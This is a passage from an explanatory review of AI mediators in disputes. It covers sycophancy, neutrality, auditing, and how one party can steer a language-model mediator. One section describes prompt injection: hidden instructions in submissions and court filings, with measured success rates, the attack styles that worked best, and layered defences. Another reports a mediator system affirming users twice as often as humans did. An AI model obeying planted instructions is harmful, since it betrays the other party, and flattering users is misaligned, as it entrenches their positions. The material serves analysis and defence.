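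But the system agreed with people too much. Bergen and Kraus found affirming content in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. After talking to the system, people rated the three issues as slightly more important, by 0.20 points on average, while those who talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. The experiment doesn't prove that affirmation caused this difference, but if both parties prepare for mediation with an assistant that keeps telling them they are right, both may arrive less willing to compromise.

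The checking module hardly helped, rejecting only 2.6% of messages, because it judged each message separately and a single encouraging reply usually looks harmless. Bergen and Kraus then made the module stricter and instructed the system to challenge vague answers and ask about the roommates' perspectives and backup plans. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Trust rose by only 0.41 points this time, which wasn't statistically significant in such a small group. Bergen and Kraus did not report how the new version affected the importance ratings, so we don't know whether it made people more flexible. Neither experiment continued to an actual negotiation.

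### Improving a deal that both sides already have

People have less to lose by being open once they have agreed on a price. Before that, a buyer with an urgent need has to hide the urgency, because the seller could hold out for more. Afterwards, the seller can't reopen the price without the buyer's consent. In 1985 the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed following an agreement with a *post-settlement settlement*, in which a third party looks for a new deal that both sides prefer, with the existing deal as the outside option.

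In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this idea with 344 people, who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. In one group, after the buyer and seller had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed them separately for three minutes. It had read their deal and their conversation, but not their private instructions. It then wrote a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted it.

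Yang and Nyarko call this program an *information fiduciary*, a third party that receives sensitive information but is constrained from using it against the person who provided it. The program owes this duty to both sides. It should use what it knows about the buyer's deadline to find a better deal for both, but not to help the seller at the buyer's expense. Some legal scholars doubt that a company can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Others reply that the law already deals with people who owe duties to several clients. Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker for a program that serves two people in a single transaction and makes no money from their information.

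The program never asked for utilities. Apart from the agreed price, it worked from what people told it in ordinary language. Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs, only one side did in nine, and neither did in one. The price stayed the same in 73 pairs and fell in the other two. The improvements came from terms that people hadn't thought to include, such as the payment date, who would handle the transfer and who would pay the fees. Only 12 of the 75 original deals had any terms besides the price, but all of the new ones did.

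People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people who had no interview. They also rated the agreement fairer (5.55 compared with 4.84). Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the extra attention, or from hearing that the program looks for "win-win" improvements. The researchers also had no independent measure of what the added terms were worth, and a pair might accept a term such as a payment date just because it does no harm.

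Yang and Nyarko recount that earlier software had much less success with the same idea. In a 1997 study, 14 pairs with an inefficient deal reached this stage, and only three improved it. In a 2016 study, 21 of 163 such pairs did. These programs calculated new deals from utilities that people had stated before negotiating. Participants in the 1997 study complained that their preferences had changed since then, much as the sellers' did in the jersey dispute. But the success rates aren't directly comparable, because the older studies measured improvement by people's numerical scores, while Yang and Nyarko counted how many pairs accepted.

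Fixing the price removes only one reason to hide information. A seller who wants a quick transfer could still tell the program that a quick one would be inconvenient, and get the buyer to pay the fees in return. People who know the interview is coming might also hold terms back from the first deal. Yang and Nyarko's participants knew, but they included extra terms slightly more often than the comparison group (12 of 75 pairs, compared with 8 of 83).

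### How much the mediator needs to know

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested the value of exact numbers by having AI agents trade with each other. One of their market designs works like this. Agent A has three units of good X and one of good Y, and agent B has one unit of X and three of Y. Each unit of X is worth 5 to A and 55 to B, and each unit of Y is worth 95 to A and 45 to B. This reference calculated the gains from two possible trades:

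| A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 X | 3 Y | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| 3 X | 1 Y | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The first trade is best overall. But if B knows exactly how much A wants Y, B can see that A would still gain from the second trade and demand that one instead.

Erdogan and colleagues tested four language models in 30 markets where B had more room than A to make demands like this. In one version, two copies of a model negotiated directly, exchanging up to eight messages. In the other, a third copy acted as mediator and was told to maximise the total gain. It proposed one trade, which the two agents accepted or rejected in private. The researchers also varied whether the agents or the mediator learned exact values, only rankings, or neither.

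With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum total gain. With only rankings or less, direct talks did better because the agents could learn about each other during them. In direct talks, all four models achieved more when given only the other side's ranking of the goods than when given its exact values. This supports sharing exact values with a mediator but keeping them confidential from the other party.

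Even in these markets, a mediator can find a good trade without numbers. The rankings alone show that A prefers Y and B prefers X, so both must gain if A gives B three units of X for three of Y. In this design, that trade also has the highest total gain. A mediator with only rankings could have proposed it, so its lower results depend partly on how well the models reasoned. It also had only one attempt, whereas a mediator using a single negotiating text would revise the draft after a rejection.

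Exact values matter more in complicated markets. With ten goods, if each side trades away everything it has in abundance, the two achieve only 43% to 72% of the maximum gain. Copies of GPT-5.1 negotiating directly achieved 64% of the maximum with rankings and 80% with exact values. The researchers supplied the true values in all these tests, whereas a mediator that gets its numbers from the parties also has to deal with exaggeration.

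Other simulations imitate real legal disputes and don't use numerical utilities. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 330 Chinese civil cases to simulate more than 14,000 mediations. The mediator works from the facts of the case, and each AI party marks the final proposal as "accept", "uncertain" or "reject". *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for mediator models built from 972 published cases. The test tracks each party's progress through four stages of behaviour change, but not which deals the party prefers. Such simulations are an inexpensive way to compare mediators, but an AI party's acceptance is weak evidence that a person would sign the same agreement.

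### Calculating a Nash solution from comparisons

Mediator.ai, an online service that launched in April 2026, tries to calculate the Nash solution without asking people for numbers. Its developer, writing as sanity (2026), in *Show HN*, had the idea after hiring a mediator for a prenuptial agreement and finding that there was no systematic way to reach the final terms. The Nash solution offered one, but it needs a utility function from each party, which even experts have trouble writing. According to sanity, language models aren't good at estimating utilities directly either, but they are good at comparisons. The service works as follows:

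1. A language model interviews each party about what it wants.
2. The model compares draft agreements on each party's behalf, and the service uses these comparisons to estimate how much each draft is worth to that party.
3. A genetic algorithm searches for the best draft. It keeps the drafts with the highest scores, combines and changes them to create new ones, and repeats the process.

The parties therefore only have to talk, and they can refuse the result. But the second step needs more information than comparisons contain. Suppose the bar in the earlier example could close at 9, 10 or 11 pm, and both the tenant and the owner prefer any of these times to court, which is worth 0 to each. Let the owner's utilities for the three times be 1, 2 and 3. The tenant prefers earlier closing, so all of these utilities fit the tenant's comparisons:

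| Tenant's utilities for 9, 10 and 11 pm | Nash products | Chosen closing time |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 3 | 10 pm |
| 9, 2, 1 | 9, 4, 3 | 9 pm |
| 10, 9, 8 | 10, 18, 24 | 11 pm |

In all three cases, the tenant would give the same answers when comparing any two of these times, or any of them with court. Yet each set of numbers leads to a different closing time. The first and last rows also have the same gaps between the closing times. They differ only in how much worse court is, which is enough to move the result from 10 to 11 pm.

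Under the Nash solution, a party can gain by exaggerating only one of its numbers. In the second row, this gives the tenant its favourite time. A commenter on sanity's post argued that exaggeration wouldn't work because someone who rates everything as a million times more important gets the same result, but that applies only when every number is raised by the same factor.

A program can get numbers from comparisons by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With a formula like the Habermas Machine's, a draft that wins more often gets a bigger points lead. These gaps measure how consistent the answers are, not how much the difference matters. If two drafts are identical except that one pays the tenant €1 more, a language model will choose that one almost every time, so the gap will be very large. If the choice is between quieter evenings and a much lower rent, the model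 may be unsure and split its answers evenly, which makes the gap zero even if the tenant cares a great deal about the outcome.

Comparisons that include gambles would determine the scale, but a language model answering for the tenant would have to guess the tenant's attitude to risk from an interview about noise. A mediator can instead choose a solution that doesn't need this scale. Gupta and colleagues' direction-based method gives the same result for all three rows of the table, as long as the tenant's ideal outcome is the same.

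The service's website uses the example of a fictional dispute between two bakery owners. They had agreed to split the business equally, but Maya now wants 70% and Daniel wants to keep his half. The service proposes 60% for Maya and 40% for Daniel, with a way for him to get back to 50% if he commits to the business again. Several commenters objected that this just splits the difference between the original agreement and Maya's new demand. The proposal may have the highest Nash product according to the service's estimates, but Daniel can't judge whether it is fair unless he can check those estimates. A swap test, which exchanges the partners' names, might reveal a bias, but it wouldn't show whether the service had correctly estimated how much each of them stood to lose.

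## How one party can steer a language-model mediator

Because a language-model mediator reads whatever the parties write, they can influence it in more ways than by lying about which draft they prefer. A party can include instructions to the model, overstate its views, write better than the other side or submit texts under several names. In a system like the Habermas Machine, these methods affect different stages.

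| Method | Stages it can affect | How it might show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a submission | Drafting, predicting rankings, revising | The draft suddenly adopts one side's position or leaves the topic | Measured for drafting |
| Overstated opinions or critiques | Drafting, predicting rankings, revising | Drafts give way on points that the party later trades away cheaply | Plausible, with measurements from related tasks |
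| Longer or more polished writing | Drafting, predicting rankings, revising | A plainer version of the same opinion produces a different draft | Plausible, with measurements from related tasks |
| One person posing as several | All stages, including real votes | Near-identical texts, shared internet addresses, people who deny taking part | Suspected in real consultations |

### Instructions in a submission

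A language model receives its task and the parties' texts together, and it can treat a sentence in a submission as part of its task. A party can exploit this by putting instructions to the model in its submission, which is called prompt injection. The party can hide these instructions from human readers, for example by using white letters on a white page.

Parties have already hidden instructions for AI systems in court filings. *Prompt Injection* (Ben Ammar and Shearman, 2026) describes a Brazilian labour court that fined a claimant's lawyers 10% of the value of the claim in May 2026, after the court's AI system detected an invisible instruction in their filing. A Connecticut judge later sanctioned a plaintiff for doing the same. That court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no effect, according to the OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection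 in Connecticut Court* (2026). Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that the judge compared the instructions to a private communication with the court, which the other side can't see or answer.

Parties in mediation normally can communicate with the mediator in private. If the tenant and the owner in the bar dispute each write to the mediator in confidence, neither reads the other's text, so the owner could include an instruction to the mediator without needing to hide it.

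Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, measured how well such instructions work when a model writes a group statement. The test used opinions people had written on 62 yes-or-no policy questions for the Habermas Machine experiment. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion in each group with an instruction, in up to 80 versions, and had seven lightweight models write statements with and without the replacement. A classifier then labelled each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing or ambiguous. The analysis kept only cases where the original statement matched the group's majority position, which left 35,521 pairs of statements.

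| Original statement | Changed to "agree" by an attack in favour | Changed to "disagree" by an attack against |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79% | 49% |
| Opposed to the attacker's position | 58% | 35% |

All seven models were most vulnerable when a group's opinions were finely balanced. Direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible worked best, while emotional appeals, invented experts and false statistics worked less well. This suggests that the models were confusing opinions with orders more than being persuaded. In nearly all the models, attacks also succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than when they favoured those of left-wing pro-independence parties. Two sides using the same trick might therefore not gain equally.

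Each attack also removed a genuine opinion. If a group splits three to two and the attack replaces one of the three, the remaining genuine opinions are tied, so some of the changes may have come from losing that opinion rather than from the one that replaced it. The models wrote a single statement each time, without the Habermas Machine's two elections. Although the groups in the data had at least three members, the results are still worrying for mediation between two parties, because two people who disagree are always evenly split.

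### Overstating a position

Suppose the tenant finds live music after 9 pm annoying but writes that it makes the flat uninhabitable. The drafting model may give the tenant more than it otherwise would. The model that predicts rankings may also place every draft with late music at the bottom of the tenant's list, which could eliminate a compromise the tenant would have accepted. Counting rankings instead of scores stops strong language from carrying extra weight in the vote, but it can't correct a ranking the model predicted from an exaggeration.

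Tessler and colleagues call on researchers to test the Habermas Machine by trying to manipulate it. Critiques are an obvious place to start, since minorities gained extra weight after the critique stage in the 2024 experiments. Those experiments didn't test whether an exaggerated critique moves a statement further than an honest one.

Some evidence comes from related tasks. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money between charities with the help of a language model. Transcripts suggested that the model could turn an extreme proposal into a reference point for the discussion, because it tended to repeat what people proposed. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) describes seven persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority, majority opinion and pity, that can bias the scores language models give when grading answers. A mediator that predicts how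 people would score drafts may have similar weaknesses.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, measured how much one hostile participant can disrupt agreement using ordinary messages. Three AI agents had ten rounds to agree on a position on a line, with a fourth agent taking part. The three agreed in 95% of runs when the fourth was neutral, 86% when a prompt told it to disrupt them and 83% when the researchers had trained it to do so. The experiment tested whether one participant can block an agreement, which any party to a mediation can already do by refusing to sign. It doesn't show that one participant can choose the outcome.

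### Writing better than the other side

A party can also gain an advantage without exaggerating. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between items, such as products or research papers, described by people or by models. The models mostly favoured the items described by models. To check whether those descriptions were simply better, the researchers also asked people to choose, and counted a bias only where the models preferred model-written text more often than people did. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. If mediators also favour model-written text, the owner could benefit from having any chatbot rewrite a submission, without knowing which model the mediator uses.

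People who write informally may be at a disadvantage even if nobody tries to manipulate the process. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that models usually learn to summarise from formal texts such as news articles and government reports, so they may misread or overlook informal comments. The mediator could then give the tenant's three angry lines less weight than the three pages from the owner's lawyer.

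Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, provide a way to measure how much advocacy sways a model's decisions. They took 15 appeal cases that had divided human judges and gave model judges the same facts with arguments from stronger or weaker model advocates. Since the facts don't change, any consistent difference in the decisions comes from the advocacy. They also examine legal content and rhetorical form separately. A mediator should respond to content rather than elegant wording, because a better argument about the likely court ruling is relevant to a settlement.

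### One person with several names

Posing as several people is a greater danger when a mediator drafts a statement for a large group than in a dispute between two known parties, where it makes little sense. In the earlier vote on the voting age, "Local" beat each alternative by three votes to two. If a supporter of "Lower" adds two fake participants with the same ranking, Lower beats Local by four votes to three and wins. The fake participants can also influence which statements reach the vote by submitting opinions and critiques.

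*New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns* (Bowling, 2026) reports on an investigation of 17,419 comments about an air-quality permit for a data centre. About 4,700 of them, mostly against the permit, came from 17 internet addresses. Another 22 were in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations but came from one computer, and several of the officials said they hadn't written or authorised them. More than 10,000 comments repeated a form letter in favour of the permit, but these came from about 9,000 addresses, most of which sent only one.

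A check for identical wording would have flagged the form letters, but thousands of people can legitimately send the same letter. Some residents said that supportive comments had used their names without permission, and checking only the addresses would have missed any false names among the letters. The attorney general said the evidence didn't establish who was responsible for any particular comment. No AI mediator was involved, but one that gave every comment equal weight would have had the same problem.

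### Defences against hidden instructions

A mediator can try to treat submissions as data rather than instructions. Gudiño-Rosero tested three layers of defence on one of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B. First, a detector deleted suspected instructions. Next, a program reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a few reasons. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to list everyone's position and work out the majority before writing the statement.

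| Defence | Statements with the wrong position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and summaries | 41.6% |
| Detector, summaries and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99% of the instructions and deleted no genuine opinions, yet the error rate fell by only about ten points. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have had another cause. The model was probably bad at counting the opinions that were left, which would explain why training it to count helped most. Giving a model a calculator instead of this training left the error rate at 29.6%.

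Even when there was no attack, the full defence changed the position of about 15% of statements compared with the undefended model. Counting is also less useful between two parties, because a one-to-one split has no majority for the model to preserve.

Detection will probably become harder. Gudiño-Rosero points out that attackers can study any published detector and write text to evade it, and that some attacks may survive the summaries. Ben Ammar and Shearman recommend screening files for invisible text and unusual characters, and agreeing at the start of an arbitration on rules for AI use. Such screening doesn't catch an instruction written in plain view that only the mediator reads.

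Fixed-format answers are safer than free text because a party that can only choose between two drafts or vote yes or no can't insert an instruction or gain an advantage by writing well. But a mediator that accepts no free text might miss issues that nobody put on its list, such as a payment date or a noise problem. A mediator could use free text to find possible terms and fixed-format answers to choose among them, though the parties could still manipulate the first stage and lie in the second.

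### Checking summaries and identities

Gudiño-Rosero suggests that a system could group similar opinions into clusters, summarise each cluster and let participants choose among the summaries before it writes a draft. This could filter out manipulative text and stop one person's polished essay from dominating the draft. It could also limit the influence of duplicates, provided the system doesn't give a cluster more weight for containing more texts. Working in stages, as in the plan for a thousand people, would initially confine an attack to one small group. Gudiño-Rosero leaves both ideas for future work, and neither helps when there are only two parties.

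People can also check how the model has summarised their own views, and automatic checks are a poor substitute for this. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that a summary can reverse a speaker's position and still score highly on standard measures. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that model-written summaries tended to under-represent minority views. A tenant who reads a summary of their own submission can correct such mistakes, but can't tell whether the owner's submission contained an exaggeration or an instruction to the model. A human mediator who can read both submissions would have a better chance of noticing either.

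Identity checks deal with fake participants, but they work best before people submit anything. When a California air-quality agency became suspicious of a flood of emails, its staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Government Technology reports that only five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. The agency said this was too few to draw a conclusion. The founder of the firm behind the campaign denied using AI for it, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

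Real people can also coordinate. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, simulated polls of 1,000 voters with verified identities, in which a program chose which arguments each voter saw. When 10% of the voters flooded the poll with arguments that repeated the same few reasons, the share of available reasons that voters saw fell from about 81% to 43%. The program had been ranking arguments partly by their links to popular ones. When it gave less weight to links that only a few people had made, the share fell only to about 60%.

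If some fake participants get through, a group can require a supermajority to change the status quo. Suppose a fraction f of the votes may be fake. A proposal then needs more than

f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2

of all votes to guarantee that most genuine voters support it. If 20% may be fake, the threshold is 60%. At one-third, it reaches two-thirds, which is the share of all the genuine votes together, so the fake voters can block any change. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports the same limit of one-third for voting rules of this kind.

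### What a veto protects

A final vote by the real parties limits the damage from all four methods. For larger groups, Zaghouani recommends that a randomly selected subset review the text before it is revised and the whole group votes on it, with a minimum turnout. In a two-party dispute, each side decides whether to sign.

Suppose the tenant would rather go to court than accept closing after 11 pm, and the owner would rather go to court than close before 9 pm. An honest process would lead to 10 pm, but the owner's hidden instruction makes the mediator propose 10:50 pm. The tenant still prefers this to court and signs. The tenant's veto ruled out any time after 11 pm, but the owner still gained 50 minutes. Every time between 9 and 11 pm is individually rational, and a manipulator can push the proposal towards the end they prefer. The more both sides stand to gain from a settlement, the wider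 this range can be.

The tenant could refuse and ask for another draft, but would need some reason to suspect the first. The experiments with biased starting drafts showed that people are poor at judging whether a draft is biased. Even the protection against a deal worse than court depends on what the tenant expects to happen in court. If the owner's text leads the mediator to exaggerate the tenant's chance of losing, the tenant may sign a deal that is worse than suing. Independent legal advice would help prevent this.

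The mediator could check for bias toward one party within the acceptable range by writing a second draft from short, plain summaries of each party's position, approved by that party. If the closing time moves from 10.50 to 10 pm, and repeated runs give the same result, something in the original wording probably caused the difference. This test can't detect a lie that also appears in the summary the owner approved.

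## Whether a mediator is neutral, and how to test it

Rewriting one party's submission in plain words and running the mediator again can show whether that party's wording changed the terms. But if the mediator itself favours one side, both drafts will have the same bias, and comparing them won't reveal it. That bias is harder to test for, partly because people mean several different things by "neutral".

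### Four meanings of "neutral"

| Meaning | What it requires | A failure in the bar dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The rule treats names alike | Exchanging the parties' names doesn't change the terms | The bar closes earlier if the tenant's name is Anna than if it is Ben |
| The process treats parties alike | Both get the same questions, time and chances to object | The mediator interviews the owner for an hour and the tenant for ten minutes |
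| Outcomes are balanced | Neither side does much worse than the other on some agreed measure | The tenant gets a deal barely better than court |
| The mediator has no stake | The mediator gains nothing from one set of terms over another | The mediator earns a share of the bar's takings |

A mediator can be neutral in one sense and not in another. Suppose again that the tenant would go to court over closing after 11 pm, and the owner over closing before 9 pm. The mediator asks both for their limits and chooses the latest closing time that both accept. This rule would give the same result if the parties exchanged names. The process also treats the parties alike, and the mediator may have nothing to gain. But the bar closes at 11 pm, so the owner gets all the benefit of the agreement and the tenant does no better than in court. Voting theorists would call this rule anonymous but not neutral,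 because they reserve "neutral" for rules that also treat the outcomes alike.

Conversely, a mediator who earns a share of the bar's takings might still propose 10 pm. That stake is a reason to check the proposal, but it doesn't prove it unfair.

Balance is the hardest of the four to test because it needs a measure. A closing time of 10 pm is halfway between the two limits in hours, but it may be a much bigger loss for the tenant than for the owner. A mediator that doesn't collect numerical utilities can't compare those losses. It can balance ranks, distances or the number of concessions, and each of these may lead to a different deal.

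### Why full neutrality is impossible

Someone has to decide which issues to negotiate, what units to measure them in, what the default is and what the first draft says, and each of these choices can affect the result. Measuring closing time in smaller units moved one of the deals above from 11.12 pm to about 10 pm, and 14 of the 15 deals in Korhonen and colleagues' second experiment followed the bias of the first draft. Leaving an issue out isn't neutral either, because if the mediator drops live music from the agenda, the owner can go on playing it.

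The usual reply is that the mediator can disclose these choices and the parties can agree to them. The parties can also share the work, for example by each writing a starting draft and tossing a coin to decide which to use. This makes the process fair, though an outcome can still favor one party.

Disclosure works only if the parties understand what they are agreeing to, and the students in Korhonen and colleagues' study were poor at judging whether a draft was biased. A mediator could therefore also show what it would have proposed with a different default or first draft. A five-minute difference in the closing time would hardly matter, but if the difference were an hour, the parties should negotiate about which default or first draft to use.

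A mediator who only wants the parties to agree isn't fully neutral, because the easiest way to get an agreement is to press whichever side is more likely to give in. Wanting an agreement also affects whether the parties can believe what the mediator tells them.

### When a biased mediator is more believable

In *Which Side Are You On?*, the political scientist Kydd (2003) argues that a party should sometimes trust a mediator who is on its side more than one who is impartial. Suppose the tenant can settle for 10.30 pm, which the owner will certainly sign, or insist on 9.30 pm, which may lead the owner to sue. Based on its own information about the owner, the mediator puts the chance that the owner would accept 9.30 pm at either 90% or 10%. The tenant will follow the mediator's advice if it is believable.

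Let the mediator's payoff be 0 if the parties settle for 10.30, −4 if they go to court, and g if they agree on 9.30. If p is the chance that the owner gives way, advising the tenant to insist is worth

p × g − 4 × (1 − p)

to the mediator, and advising the tenant to settle is worth 0. The table shows which advice is better for mediators with different values of g.

| Mediator | g | If the owner will probably give way | If the owner will probably sue |
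|---|---|---|---|
| On the owner's side | −1 | Settle | Settle |
| Indifferent to the closing time | 0 | Settle | Settle |
| On the tenant's side | 1 | Insist | Settle |
| Extremely partial to the tenant | 40 | Insist | Insist |

The impartial mediator always advises the tenant to settle, since that removes any risk of a court case. The tenant therefore learns nothing from the advice. Only the third mediator's advice depends on what it knows, so the tenant can believe only that mediator when it says to give way. With these numbers, g has to be between about 0.44 and 36.

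Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent Argentina's leader a warning that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and the Argentines didn't believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, that NATO was preparing a ground invasion. Russia was close to Serbia, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges a rival account, in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the threat of invasion wasn't important.

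The argument covers only one part of a mediator's work, telling one side how determined the other is. The conclusion is different for building trust. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) finds that a mediator with no commitment to honesty is credible in a single round only if it cares about the issue, holds moderate views and isn't too averse to conflict. A mediator that favours one side isn't credible, and neither is one that only wants cooperation.

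Kydd's 2003 model also assumes that the mediator has independent information. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, study a mediator that knows only what the parties tell it. They prove that such a mediator, whatever its biases, can't achieve anything the parties couldn't achieve by talking directly before they bargain. A party that would bluff to its opponent will also bluff to a mediator whose word the opponent believes. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed records of international disputes from 1937 to 1985, and found that passing on information had no significant effect when the mediator had no information of its own.

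Their theorem applies to private information that matters only to the party who has it, such as how much that party dislikes going to court. So it doesn't cover Casella and colleagues' experiment, where a player's strength also changed what the opponent would get from fighting. The theorem also assumes fully strategic parties, whereas real parties may need help to notice a good trade.

An AI mediator usually knows only what the parties tell it, so Kydd's argument is a weak reason to build a biased one. In economic theory, mediators sometimes let talks fail on purpose so that bluffing stays risky. Kydd objects that these mediators are automatons, and that a real mediator who wants peace wouldn't do this. A program could, and the computer in Casella and colleagues' experiment did. This may be an advantage of software, but the parties need some way to check that the program follows its published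 rule.

### An agent who earns more from a higher price

A mediator with an open financial stake can also be useful. *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary* (Yamaguchi, 2025) models an agent who proposes a price to a seller and a buyer and earns a percentage of it if both accept. Estate agents often work this way. The commission gives the agent a reason to prefer a high price, which favours the seller.

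In an example that fits the model, half of sellers value a painting at €4,000 and half at €7,000, while 60% of buyers value it at €6,000 and 40% at €10,000. Each person knows only their own value. If the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, a seller who values the painting at €4,000 will ask for €10,000. That price gives a 40% chance of gaining €6,000, for an expected gain of €2,400, while asking for €6,000 gives a certain gain of €2,000. Buyers who value the painting at €6,000 therefore never get it, even when the seller values it at only €4,000.

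An agent with a very small commission can do better. In the best case, the agent proposes €6,000 to every seller with the lower value. If both parties have the higher value, the agent proposes €10,000 three-quarters of the time and otherwise €6,000, which the seller refuses. The agent receives only a recommended price, based on what the parties report in confidence. When the recommendation is €6,000, the agent has no reason to raise it to €10,000, because the parties would accept the higher price only half as often.

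| Who proposes the price | Average total gain |
|---|---|
| The seller | €1,800 |
| An agent with a small commission, at best | €2,250 |
| An unbiased agent, at best | €2,400 |

Yamaguchi proves that a biased agent can improve on the seller's offer only if the commission is low enough. With a large commission, the agent always proposes the high price, as the seller would. These results are upper limits on what communication could achieve, so they don't predict what a particular agent will do. They show that a mediator with a stake in the outcome can still be useful, though an unbiased one always does at least as well in this model.

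### How neutral language models are

Language models don't earn commissions, but they may still favour one side. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about 900 questions with two defensible answers. One was whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models worked in different roles:

- As answerers, they could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
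- As judges, they compared two arguments of up to 100 words, one for each side, and could declare a tie. In a separate test, they scored each argument by itself.
- As debaters, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

All five models were much less neutral when they compared two arguments than when they answered directly. Debates also reduced neutrality on most topics, though the two Llama models became more neutral on a few. Scoring arguments separately gave mixed results, partly because the models often gave equal scores to two well-written arguments.

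These models were least neutral when choosing between drafts, which a mediator may have to do. A model that sounds balanced in conversation may still favor one side when it ranks proposals, so the parties should test it on the task it will do. They should also let it answer "equally good", because in early trials GPT-4o rarely gave a neutral answer unless the prompt offered one.

Radharapu and colleagues measured neutrality by counting ties, so their scores don't show whether a judge favours one party. A judge that never declared a tie and chose winners by tossing a coin would score zero for neutrality but favour nobody. The models' choices weren't purely random, though. For example, they tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence. A mediator with a similar habit would help whichever party prefers the present arrangement. The judges' neutrality scores changed little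 when different models debated. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Two of the 2026 studies described above come closer to measuring whether a mediator favors one side. Gudiño-Rosero's hidden instructions worked better for some political parties' positions than for others. In Hale and Gratch's jersey dispute, only the sellers' gain over human mediation was significant, but people always played the seller and GPT-4o the buyer. The difference could therefore come from the role, from who was human or from a biased mediator. Swapping the roles would help separate these explanations.

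### Checking that the mediator followed its rule

An audit can proceed in this order, starting with the checks that are easiest to interpret:

1. Publish the rule.
2. Log the questions and answers.
3. Recompute the result.
4. Run swap tests.
5. Vary the wording, units and starting draft.
6. Inspect the model for hidden aims.

The published rule should include the default, the units, the way of breaking ties, the version of the language model and the instructions it receives. The mediator has to publish all this before the case begins. Otherwise, it could pick a rule afterwards to produce a particular result. If the mediator uses random numbers, it should also fix them in advance. It can keep them secret until the end if it first publishes their cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the numbers.

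The log should include the drafts the mediator discarded, since a mediator can favour one side by never showing the option that is best for the other side. If the result comes from a fixed procedure such as fallback bargaining or the Schulze method, anyone with the rule and the log can recompute it.

A language model's output is harder to recompute, because its wording can vary between runs. Tessler and colleagues argue that developers should build fairness into separate parts of an AI mediator, such as the part that combines people's rankings. An auditor can then check the vote count exactly and test the drafting and predictions in other ways. If one model reads the submissions and writes the final terms in a single step, the auditor has no vote count to check.

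Recomputing the result shows that the mediator followed its rule, but the rule may still be unfair. The mediator that always chose the latest acceptable closing time would pass this check.

### What the parties can check by themselves

Without an auditor, each party sees only its own answers and the proposal. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) examines how an auctioneer can exploit this. Cheating is safe if everything each bidder sees has an "innocent explanation", meaning that it could also have happened under the rules. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If you bid $100 and the auctioneer charges you $99, you can't tell whether someone else bid $99 or the auctioneer made it up. Akbarpour and Li call a procedure *credible* if following the rules is at least as good for the person running it as any safe way of cheating.

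The same problem arises when a mediator revises a single draft and adopts a change only if both parties vote yes. If the mediator adopts a change that the tenant rejected, the tenant knows it broke the rule. But if the tenant votes yes and the mediator keeps the old draft, the owner may have voted no. A mediator that favours the owner can therefore block changes the tenant wants by pretending that the owner rejected them. The tenant's veto doesn't prevent this, but a record of the owner's votes would expose it.

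A rule can make honesty the best policy for the parties without making it the best policy for the mediator. Suppose a mediator uses constrained shortlisting to choose a closing time from 9 to 11 pm. The tenant privately accepts any time up to 10.30 pm and the owner accepts every time, so the mediator should propose the middle package, 10 pm. Even though both parties answered honestly, the mediator could propose 10.30 pm instead, and the tenant couldn't rule out that the owner had refused anything earlier.

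Akbarpour and Li prove that auctions face a similar conflict. Among auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and charge only the winner, none can have all three of these properties:

- Everyone bids once, in private.
- Honest bidding is always best.
- The auctioneer has no reason to cheat.

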